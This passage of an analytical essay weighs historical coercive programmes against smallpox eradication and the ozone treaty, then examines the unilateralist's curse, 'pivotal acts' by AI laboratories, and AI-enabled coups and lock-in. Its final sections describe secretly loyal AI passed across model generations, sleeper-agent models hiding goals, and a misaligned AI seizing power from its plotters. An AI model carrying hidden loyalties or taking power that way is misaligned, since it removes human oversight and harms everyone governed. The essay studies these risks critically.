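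Foreign governments and international institutions encouraged India's programme. The historian Matthew Connelly describes in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) how President Lyndon Johnson used food aid in the 1960s to press India on birth control. The World Bank, the United Nations and Sweden helped pay for India's population work in the 1970s. Robert McNamara, the Bank's president, visited India in November 1976 and praised the government's political will. In 1983, the year of China's mass sterilisations, the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of the Chinese campaign.

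Censorship kept Indian newspapers from reporting much of this and kept Gandhi from learning how angry people were. When she relaxed it for the 1977 election, opposition candidates made sterilisation a central issue. Her Congress party won none of the 139 seats in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, northern states where the drive had been harsh, but held most of its seats in the south, where it had been less coercive. Northern voters had other grievances too, including arrests and slum clearances. The new government ended the compulsion, and sterilisations fell below one million the following year.

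The contrast with China suggests, but doesn't prove, that democracy helped end India's drive sooner. The drive lasted less than two years at full strength, and it ended soon after the public could discuss it and vote. China had neither a free press nor a national vote, so people could object only by disobeying. Partly because of their resistance, the leadership began in 1984 to let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl, but it kept the rest of the policy for three more decades.

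Elections did not correct everything in India. Later governments avoided vasectomy because it had become politically dangerous, and relied heavily on sterilising poor women, often in crowded temporary camps. In 2014 at least 13 women died after operations at camps in the state of Chhattisgarh. Still, India's fertility had fallen to about two children per woman by 2020 without another national coercive campaign. The decline took longer than China's, but it suggests that mass compulsion was unnecessary even if India did need lower fertility.

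### James Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott examined well-intentioned schemes that went disastrously wrong, including Soviet collective farms and Tanzania's forced resettlement of peasants into villages. He found that the worst cases combined four conditions. The state had reduced a complicated society to records and categories it could administer. Its planners had too much faith in science, an attitude Scott called high modernism. The government was authoritarian enough to impose the plan, and civil society was too weak to resist.

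China fits these conditions well. Village workers kept records of women's pregnancies and even their menstrual cycles, Song supplied the high modernism, and thirty years of Communist rule had left no independent organisation to oppose the party. The fourth condition was weaker in the villages, where the government had to compromise.

India fits Scott's conditions less well. Its officials had much poorer records, but this did not protect people, because an official with a quota and no reliable list took whoever was easiest to catch, including old men and bachelors. Gandhi had jailed her opponents without destroying their parties, so civil society was suppressed only for a time. Scott's conditions seem to better explain how long a bad scheme lasts than whether a government will attempt one.

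Critics often say that Scott chose schemes that had failed, the same mistake Geddes found in research on economic growth. Sewers, vaccination and clean water also required officials to count and standardise people, often with great confidence and some force. Scott acknowledged that planning can do good, but did not study its successes in the same way. He also valued local practical knowledge, which isn't always better than science. Before vaccination, people in parts of South Asia protected their children by infecting them with material from smallpox sores, which usually worked but could start new outbreaks.

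### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication was the sort of plan Scott distrusted, and it succeeded. The danger was clear without a model, because when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was already infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million.

Doctors had also been using a smallpox vaccine since 1796 but lacked a reliable way to reach everyone. India tried to vaccinate its entire population in the 1960s, but outbreaks continued. In late 1966, a team in Nigeria that was short of vaccine found that it could stop outbreaks by isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. Other countries copied the method after seeing it work.

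Smallpox causes a visible rash and has no animal host, so health workers could learn within weeks whether they had contained an outbreak. In 1973 Indian teams began searching house to house and found thousands of cases that officials had not reported. The programme later paid rewards to people who reported a case, whereas the Chinese government punished officials who delivered bad news.

The historian Paul Greenough documented intimidation and force in the last stages of the smallpox vaccination campaign in India and Bangladesh, between 1973 and 1975. Vaccinators, some of them led by American doctors, broke into homes at night and held down people who refused. Greenough argued that such methods leave resentment that can harm later vaccination campaigns. Defenders can reply that one infected person could restart an epidemic, so people who refused endangered their neighbours. That argument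 is much stronger than the case for forced sterilisation, because the threat was immediate and forced vaccination harms a person less. But it doesn't show that force was necessary in each village, and many places eliminated the disease without it.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Teams kept searching for more cases for two years, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, and there was no longer any reason to force it on anyone.

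### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer was more like Song's, because it began as a calculation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Between 1979 and 1984, American scientific panels cut their forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. The forecasters were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they underestimated the danger. In 1985 British scientists announced that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted.

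Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. States therefore need not wait for certainty before they restrict something. But the first version was cautious, requiring only a freeze and then a 50% cut in the main CFCs over about a decade, partly because industry did not yet have substitutes for every use. It also required regular reviews by scientific and technical panels. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes arrived, governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, which rich countries finished for most uses by 1996.

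The treaty did put pressure on countries that stayed out, by requiring members to restrict trade in these chemicals with them. From 1990 it also gave poorer countries money and extra time to comply. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. The ozone layer is expected to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

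### What differed

| Programme | The danger | The remedy beforehand | Bad news | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-child policy | Exaggerated | Untested; a milder policy was working | Officials hid or rejected it | About 30 years, which the government overran |
| India's sterilisation drive | Real hunger, exaggerated forecasts | Safe surgery when done well; mass compulsion untested | Censored until early 1977 | None |
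| Smallpox eradication | Real and visible | Proven vaccine, containment tested locally | Teams searched for it | Two years without a case |
| Montreal Protocol | Real, and underestimated | Partly tested, so cuts came in stages | Regular panels reported it | A date for each chemical |

The programmes also differed in consent. Governments agreed to both successful ones, and most individuals accepted vaccination or barely noticed that their refrigerators contained a different gas. The Chinese and Indian programmes needed force because they took away something people wanted very much. This difference is also the main reason to be careful with the comparison. Replacing a chemical is easier than changing how many children people have, and the successful programmes might have worked even with worse institutions.

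A programme could fail even when the danger was real and well known. India tried for years to eliminate smallpox through mass vaccination, without success. Its programme recovered because staff could see that the method was failing and were free to change it. China, by contrast, kept its one-child policy after its own census had undermined the forecast behind it.

These cases support two failure conditions, untested remedies and suppressed feedback. The evidence that imposing an untested remedy leads to needless repression is weak to moderate, because it comes from four dissimilar programmes and the Montreal Protocol succeeded with a remedy that was only partly tested. The evidence that suppressing feedback prolongs mistakes is moderate. Suppressed feedback explains why China's policy outlasted its justification by decades, and it is consistent with the history of grain requisition in Russia.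 Neither population programme created a new regime, so both conditions concern how repressive an existing government becomes and how long it persists in a mistake. Feedback also tends to be suppressed where nobody can remove the rulers, and these cases can't fully separate the effects of the two.

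## Models and moral arguments about acting alone

China's one-child policy was the mistake of a single government. With advanced AI, several laboratories and governments could each become able to take a drastic step, and it would happen if any one of them approved. Each has to consider whether its own forecast is right, what it can learn from the others' restraint, how rivals will react to its plans, whether the expected benefit exceeds the harm, and whether the danger of extinction could excuse what it does.

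### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that an action would do more harm than good, and that n actors could each carry it out alone. Each studies the question separately and has a chance e of wrongly approving the action. An actor gets the answer right with probability 1 − e, so all n get it right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 10%, a lone actor makes the mistake 10% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The chance rises because more actors could be wrong, even though each is no more careless than a lone actor.

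Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. In their model, each actor estimates the value of the action with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%. This happens even though everyone is trying to do good and the estimates are accurate on average, because the actor with the highest estimate decides whether the action is taken.

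Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because Germany might be working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Whether his decision was a mistake is still debatable, but keeping the secret required every physicist who had the same idea to stay silent.

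The formula requires the actors' errors to be independent. If all five had relied on the same faulty study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would stay near 10%. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers, so 41% is probably too high for five of them. But shared errors also make the companies' agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

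The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an action. If an action were worthwhile and each of five independent actors had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a rule requiring unanimity would stop it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples. MIRI's draft treaty could suffer from both problems, since any member may strike based on its own reading of the evidence, while either leading country might be able to block a finding that it had struck wrongly. A majority vote among five independent actors, each with a 10% chance of error, would be wrong less than 1% of the time, whether or not the action was worthwhile.

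### Deference and disobedience

The obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. An actor who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse by asking how good the action is likely to be, given that everyone else who could take it has decided not to. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, a lone actor should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two possible actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1.

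Few people can do that calculation for a real decision, so the remaining remedy is to act as the group decides, even while disagreeing with it. Actors might obey existing laws, hold a vote, or go ahead only if they believe a vote would favour it. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to overrate an action. American microbiologists acted as a group in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

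Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought an action unwise may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those with the means would be biased towards going ahead. A vote among laboratories with powerful AI would have this defect, since it would leave out everyone who had declined to build such a system because they thought it too dangerous. It would also leave out nearly all the people the decision would affect.

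Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that many fields already have institutions that keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the problem. He thought the curse mattered most for rare and extreme disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would combine all three.

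A more basic objection is that deference can block good acts. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, lists people who were right to defy those around them, including Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already discourage independent action enough.

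Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, but suspect that people remember the successes better. They also argue that if past societies were far too deferential, a bias towards acting alone could have been useful then but may not be useful everywhere now.

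Petrov, Tubman and Ellsberg are poor support for a pivotal act because none of them imposed a hard-to-reverse step on the whole world. Petrov's decision made an irreversible step less likely, Tubman freed people from someone else's coercion, and Ellsberg gave the public information and let people judge it. Their examples are a good reason to protect dissent and whistleblowing inside an AI laboratory, and that protection is compatible with forbidding the laboratory to disable its rivals.

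Commenters on the essay raised the better objection that the model requires everyone to be pursuing the common good. A laboratory's competitors might refrain from destroying the world's AI chips simply because they make money from them, and their restraint would then be weak evidence about whether destroying the chips is wise. The laboratory could fairly discount its competitors' opinions for this reason, but that would not justify ignoring informed outsiders who gain nothing from the race.

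### What the plan does before anyone acts

The unilateralist's curse arises when someone decides whether to act. Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that much of the harm would come earlier, while a laboratory was still planning to shut down the others by force. The laboratory would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As the staff grew, they would start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If the laboratory acquired a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence.

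Competitors would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs. They would fear for their property, and perhaps for their safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong, so they would take more risks to finish first. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive would have reason to worry about employees of this kind, since one of them might sneak the AI out on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

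All this is a prediction, and Critch did not present a case of a laboratory that had tried it. But a similar fear of falling behind influenced German generals in 1914, and competitors could feel that fear even if the laboratory's plan were not sincere. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI laboratory to shut down the rest, and others who joked about melting every chip factory, and a nervous competitor might not be able to tell which were joking.

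Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware quickly if an AI escapes or a country builds one recklessly, but he does not want AI laboratories to do the planning. A laboratory could instead show its new capabilities to influential people who had doubted they were possible, and those people could help regulate these capabilities.

Yudkowsky objected that Critch's distributed network for shutting down rogue AI would be just as coercive as unilateral action. He thought it sounded milder only because Critch had left out the details, and said nobody could compare the two approaches until Critch supplied them.

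Other readers tried to fill in some of them. One pointed out that a device able to emit a large enough electromagnetic pulse might amount to a missile, so a false alarm could mean firing on another country. Another doubted that the network could ever detect rogue AI reliably. If it reacted to weak signs, it would shut down ordinary computers, and if it waited for strong ones, a capable AI could stay below the threshold. Frequent updates might improve detection but would give an attacker another way in. A single laboratory that tried to suppress every hostile AI would face the same problems.

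Dividing the work does change the kind of mistake to expect. Suppose five institutions each have an independent 10% chance of error. If all five had to consent, they would wrongly start the process only once in 100,000 times, compared with 41% of the time if any one could start it alone. But they would also block a justified intervention 41% of the time. Whether requiring unanimous consent is better depends partly on how soon a disaster would follow if nobody intervened.

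A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for keeping single acts among the options because they expect some AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless somebody intervenes. The commenter also expects careful laboratories to be slower than careless ones already. On this view, extra steps would make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster but would give careless projects more time to cause one first. The commenter compares this to American regulators blocking early COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Another reader replied that people who look only for one decisive act overlook small changes that could add up to the same result.

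Critch's plan also assumes that institutions can be persuaded. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people favour pivotal acts because they expect to fail at persuading the United Nations or anyone else. Yudkowsky has since become a little more hopeful. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes how he told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country would be just as dangerous. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks his advice may have had some influence, and writes that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than he once believed. An amendment to a proposal is much less than a treaty, but it is evidence that persuasion can achieve something.

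### An expected-value threshold

A calculation of whether force would do more good than harm depends heavily on how much persuasion could achieve. Harms are measured relative to human extinction, which counts as 1. If nobody acts, the chance of extinction is p. Force would remove a share s of that risk, leaving p(1 − s). It would also bring a chance q of a lasting bad regime, whose harm relative to extinction is L, and an added chance b of causing the catastrophe. The expected harm of force is then p(1 − s) + qL + b.

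The best alternative that developers would consent to removes a share m of the risk, so its expected cost is p(1 − m). Force is better only if its cost is lower, which simplifies to

p(s − m) > qL + b

This approximation leaves out the possible harms of the consensual alternative, such as a treaty that leads to abuses of power. It also adds together dangers that partly overlap, so it counts some of the risk of extinction twice.

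Suppose force would remove 30% of the risk and carry a 40% chance of a lasting regime a quarter as bad as extinction, with no added chance of causing the catastrophe. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, which the table compares with the left-hand side.

| Chance of extinction without action (p) | Alternative removes nothing (m = 0) | Alternative removes 10% (m = 0.1) | Alternative removes 20% (m = 0.2) |
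|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03, fails | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 0.5 | 0.15, passes | 0.10, breaks even | 0.05, fails |
| 0.8 | 0.24, passes | 0.16, passes | 0.08, fails |

Most arguments about drastic action concern p. A Lawfare review of the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called its central thesis unproven because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions. But the answers make no difference in the last column, where a consensual alternative would remove 20% of the risk, because even someone certain of extinction would only break even by using force. People who agree that the danger is 80% can therefore still disagree about force if one expects diplomacy to fail completely and the other expects it to do some good.

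Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning against private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He compares it to killing puppies to save a child with cancer, which doesn't work however certain the diagnosis is. In the inequality, s is zero, and no value of p can make up for that.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If the AI that a laboratory used for a pivotal act had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the action would fail even at p = 0.8 with no alternative. This possibility is awkward for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's view that an AI strong enough for the task could not also be too weak to be dangerous.

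A subtler problem is the meaning of q, and correcting for it favours force. The calculation needs the overall chance that people survive and live under a bad regime. If 40% is instead the chance of such a regime given that people survive, it has to be multiplied by the chance of survival, which is 44% when p is 0.8. The loss from tyranny then falls from 0.10 to about 0.04, and force passes even in the last column. Someone who thinks extinction is very likely has less reason to worry about a bad regime, because people probably won't survive to live under it.

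The unilateralist's curse also applies to this calculation. In the original example, with p at 0.8 and m at 0.2, the action is slightly harmful, with a net value of −0.02. If five actors estimated that value with independent errors whose standard deviation was 0.1, each would have a 42% chance of finding it positive, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 93%. Somebody whose calculation barely favours force should therefore not act on it.

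History can inform most of the inputs, though none of them precisely.

| Input | What the historical cases can inform | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| p, the risk without action | How often confident forecasters were right about a danger | Whether superintelligence would kill anyone |
| s, the share force removes | Whether attacks ended a weapons programme or only delayed it | Whether AI research would be easier to suppress |
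| m, the share consent removes | How far nonproliferation and the Montreal Protocol worked | Whether an AI agreement would be harder to reach or verify |
| q, the chance of a bad regime | What followed revolutions, coups and imposed governments | How power based on AI would differ |
| L, the cost of that regime | How many people past regimes killed and how long they lasted | The cost of one that never ended |
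| b, the added chance of catastrophe | Cases where an attack made the danger worse, as Osirak may have done | How often a powerful AI would fail its makers |

The 40% for q is only an illustration. It is not absurd, since half of the successful coups against dictators between 1990 and 2015 led to a new dictatorship, but those countries were already dictatorships. The evidence on q and m is still better than the evidence on p, which gets most of the attention.

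### Emergencies and just causes

Many people think some actions are wrong even when they are expected to do more good than harm, and philosophers have asked whether a terrible enough danger could justify an exception. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that Britain was justified in deliberately bombing German civilians while it faced defeat by the Nazis. *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, a later study of his argument, gives three conditions for such a "supreme emergency". The state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose, and defeat must mean extreme and widespread violations of human rights. Walzer held that even then the act is wrong and those who order it are guilty.

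Critics say that this exception contradicts Walzer's objections to utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that it is narrow enough to be consistent with them. Britain's bombing of Germany shows why it would have to be narrow. Walzer thought the emergency had passed by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

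Human extinction is terrible enough to meet Walzer's last condition. The others are harder to meet, because a company training a large model is not committing aggression in the ordinary sense, and a disputed forecast does not make the disaster imminent. A defender of pivotal acts could reply that by the time the danger from superintelligence is obvious, it will be too late. This is a serious objection to requiring imminence, but the requirement also gives other people a chance to see the danger for themselves instead of relying on the actor's word.

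In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether a society's enemies could also invoke the supreme emergency exception. Rival AI laboratories clearly could. If one laboratory may destroy its rivals' hardware because their systems might kill everyone, a rival that distrusts the first laboratory's system may destroy that laboratory's hardware first.

In 2013 the philosopher Allen Buchanan examined the ethics of revolution in cases where the cause is just, against a severe tyranny that will not yield to peaceful pressure. He argued that even then revolutionaries face a problem of authority, because people under such a government have no reliable way to choose who should act for them. Most also have good reason to let others take the risks, so would-be leaders are tempted to force people to join, or to provoke the government into atrocities that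 will win them support. Luxemburg's views fit this distinction between a just cause and the right to lead, since she supported the Bolsheviks' seizure of power but criticized how they used it.

The extinction argument can supply a just cause, but it does not show that a particular laboratory has the right to act for everyone. Laboratories in democracies also have much less excuse for acting alone than Buchanan's revolutionaries, because they can publish their evidence and lobby for laws, and their proposals can be voted down.

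### Distant goods and distant dangers

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that planning for an ideal society leads to violence. People cannot settle scientifically which ideal is best, so the planners must win over or crush those who prefer another. Because people may also change their minds during the long time the work takes, the planners have to suppress criticism to keep them committed to the plan. Popper proposed fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead, and held that no generation should suffer for the sake of a later one's happiness.

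Preventing extinction does not look utopian by this test. Like fighting disease, it aims to avoid an evil, and the people it would save include everyone alive now. But Popper preferred to target concrete evils because people already suffer from them and can describe them, which makes agreement through discussion much easier. Nobody can yet describe extinction by superintelligence from experience, so disagreements about it are closer to disagreements about a utopia in how hard they are to settle.

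Popper accepted some uses of force. He wanted institutions that could distinguish aggression from defence, and saw no reason why an international police force could not succeed. He rejected utopian violence even though he feared that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade. His argument is compatible with a lawfully enforced treaty, but hard to reconcile with one laboratory deciding for everyone.

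The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer also worries about long-term aims. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make every other problem seem tiny and almost any measure seem justified. He compares it to Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes, and to the Nazis' thousand-year Reich. He does not say that people who study extinction want atrocities, but points out that Marx never contemplated Stalin's terror either. *Democratising Risk* likewise argues that the study of existential risk could increase other catastrophic risks, and proposes a democratic and risk-averse approach.

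One reader of Singer's essay objected that this argument would also discredit good causes. Someone could have told the young Singer that people might one day use his concern for billions of suffering farm animals to justify violence, and he would rightly have carried on. The reader is right that a claim can be true even if fanatics could misuse it. Singer's comparison is more useful as a warning about how to act on such a claim. He recommends measures that also help people alive now, such as education and reducing poverty, because they are worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Other readers doubted that these measures would reduce the risk of extinction nearly as much as work aimed directly at it, and they are probably right.

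Yudkowsky made perhaps the most relevant argument against seizing power in 2008, long before he wrote about burning GPUs. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the present rulers, and then to be corrupted once they had power. A person's feeling that seizing power would help everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would. He proposes a rule against cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He avoided the weaker wording "when it seems like" a benefit because people would answer that in their case it really was one.

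This rule makes an exception for a well-designed AI, which he thought would no more become corrupt than its transistors would bleed. The exception does not cover the people who would launch a pivotal act, because they would be human, and probably frightened and short of time. It may not cover their AI either, since nobody can yet check what goals such a system would pursue.

### Whether extinction outweighs any tyranny

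A defender of drastic action can answer all these arguments by saying that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. If so, L is close to zero and the chance of a bad regime hardly matters. In the example where force was not worthwhile, with p at 0.8 and m at 0.2, setting L to zero makes it worthwhile as long as b is below 0.08.

But the reply removes only one term from the inequality, leaving p(s − m) > b. Force must still reduce the danger by more than the best consensual alternative would, and must not cause too much of the danger itself. Two objections to force concern this condition and don't depend on how bad tyranny is. One is Critch's argument that planning a pivotal act makes rivals rush, and the other is the worry that a laboratory would be trusting an AI it could not fully check.

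L is also unlikely to be close to zero. Extinction seems incomparably worse than tyranny mainly because it would prevent all future generations from living. But anyone who counts those generations must also count what they would lose under a dictatorship that AI had made permanent. Counting only people alive today can make a long tyranny a smaller loss, but it also means that the loss from extinction is no longer almost infinite.

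Preventing one disaster may be worth less than it appears, even to people who care about the distant future. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, including this one. Removing this century's risk therefore adds 20% of five centuries, or one century, to humanity's expected future. If the risk were 50%, survivors could expect two centuries, and removing this century's risk would add half of that, which is again one century. The gain is enormous only if later centuries are much safer.

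Many people who fear superintelligence think the danger would be mostly over once somebody solved alignment. If so, a pivotal act that secured enough time to solve it could be very valuable. But if nobody solved alignment, whoever had suppressed AI research would have to keep suppressing it, and the longer that lasted, the more it would matter who they were.

The reply would also justify force by too many actors. If tyranny counts for almost nothing, even a 1% chance of extinction would justify force that reduced the risk slightly more than diplomacy could and added almost no risk of its own. Governments that feared engineered pandemics or nuclear war could make the same argument, as Bertrand Russell did when he recommended threatening the Soviet Union. Each additional actor who accepts the argument worsens the unilateralist's curse by making it more likely that somebody will act by mistake.

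The failure condition is that an actor goes ahead on its own estimate after others who knew as much had refrained. The mathematical support for this condition is strong where the actors share aims and make independent errors. The historical evidence that such action led to worse regimes is weak, because it consists of a few examples that supporters and critics each chose to suit their case. The evidence that planning such an act would make rivals rush is also weak, though the mechanism is plausible and nobody would want to test it.

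## What advanced AI would change in the historical pattern

The rulers in the historical cases all needed other people, and those people could refuse. When Wolfgang Kapp's soldiers occupied Berlin in March 1920, officials ignored his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and he gave up within days. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days after commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. Someone with advanced AI might not need officials, workers or commandos, so a bad regime could be more likely than history suggests, and harder to remove. But controls on AI might be easier to enforce than past controls on grain or pregnancy, because a large data centre is much harder to hide.

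### Ruling without helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They assume the AI is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think company executives, heads of state and senior officers would be most likely to try.

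One route is open loyalty, in which a government replaces its staff or soldiers with AI that obeys the leader, perhaps without anyone intending a coup. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow orders. But if the robots' training doesn't specify what to do when orders conflict with the law, they may carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

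AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. An executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, until the company's AI was running an army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced systems to hide it better.

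Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that within four months of AI fully automating AI research, software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A rival a few months behind might then be helpless. The leading group could hack the army's machines or design its own weapons in secret.

Coup plotters have never needed many helpers to take office. Forethought cites a 1967 coup by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) and a 1981 coup by ten soldiers in Ghana. But plotters have needed the rest of the army not to intervene, and then people to run the country. AI could remove both needs, and the new ruler could afterwards replace even the people who had helped. Revolutionary regimes have lasted partly because war gave them loyal armies, and AI could provide a loyal army without a war.

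*Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure, because the police can't threaten an AI agent into confessing and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and disaffected. The point about threats is good if AI turns out to be hard to align. The point about citizens is weaker, because unemployed people can't strike and their anger matters less to a ruler whose soldiers are machines.

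Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and auditors would search the models, training data and code for such loyalties. Security would have to hold even against a company's senior executives. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments would avoid putting all advanced AI work into one project unless they had to. A powerful leader could still remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues hope that in some cases the leader would need other people's cooperation to do so, and that many people would never think of seizing power without an easy opportunity.

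The safeguards would also hinder a pivotal act. An AI that follows the law will not destroy competitors' hardware, so a laboratory planning to do this would need a version without that restriction, controlled by a few trusted people. A coup plotter would want the same thing. Forethought's list of possible motives for seizing power includes the belief that a global catastrophe will otherwise follow.

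### How long such a regime could last

Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. *What the Future Holds*, another version of the post, notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin and that China relaxed after Mao. Caplan thought rivalry with freer countries made succession harder. A totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma.

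In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance, which he admitted involved guesswork, that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify creating such a government.

Later writers have described how AI could solve the succession problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that human supporters may waver, whereas a regime could give AI permanent values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. The regime could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill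 compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. He also suggests that a ruler might survive as a digital copy, and gives the example of a Politburo made up entirely of copies of Stalin.

No regime has ever been permanent, which is a reason to doubt that one could be. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a fixed state, as a roulette ball does after an unpredictable spin. Death, rebellion, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and advanced technology might remove all four. This is a reasonable argument that permanent rule is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

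The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would not help anyone living before then. His more practical criticism is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

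*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this outcome fairly unlikely because it would take several unlikely steps, beginning with dominance over a large part of the world. That is more reassuring about ordinary dictators than about a successful pivotal act or a national project that won control of AI everywhere, since either of those would already have achieved dominance.

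MacAskill's scheme also requires AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Permanent rule of this kind is impossible if nobody can build such AI, and there is much less reason for a pivotal act if everybody can. The danger of lock-in is greatest, and a pivotal act looks most attractive, when one group can control its AI and believes that others can't control theirs.

### Relying on an AI that nobody can check

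In January 1933 the conservatives around Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor because they expected to control him. Within six months every party but his own was gone. A laboratory that used a powerful AI to stop its rivals would be taking a similar risk, and it would know even less about the AI's goals than the conservatives knew about Hitler's. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about states, which might win a decisive advantage through superintelligence and then find that the AI was in charge.

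According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, using AI to seize power would make losing control of it more likely. The plotters have to trust the AI with the job and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself even if its owners appear to win. Forethought likewise expects that a coup with a deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI turned on the plotters.

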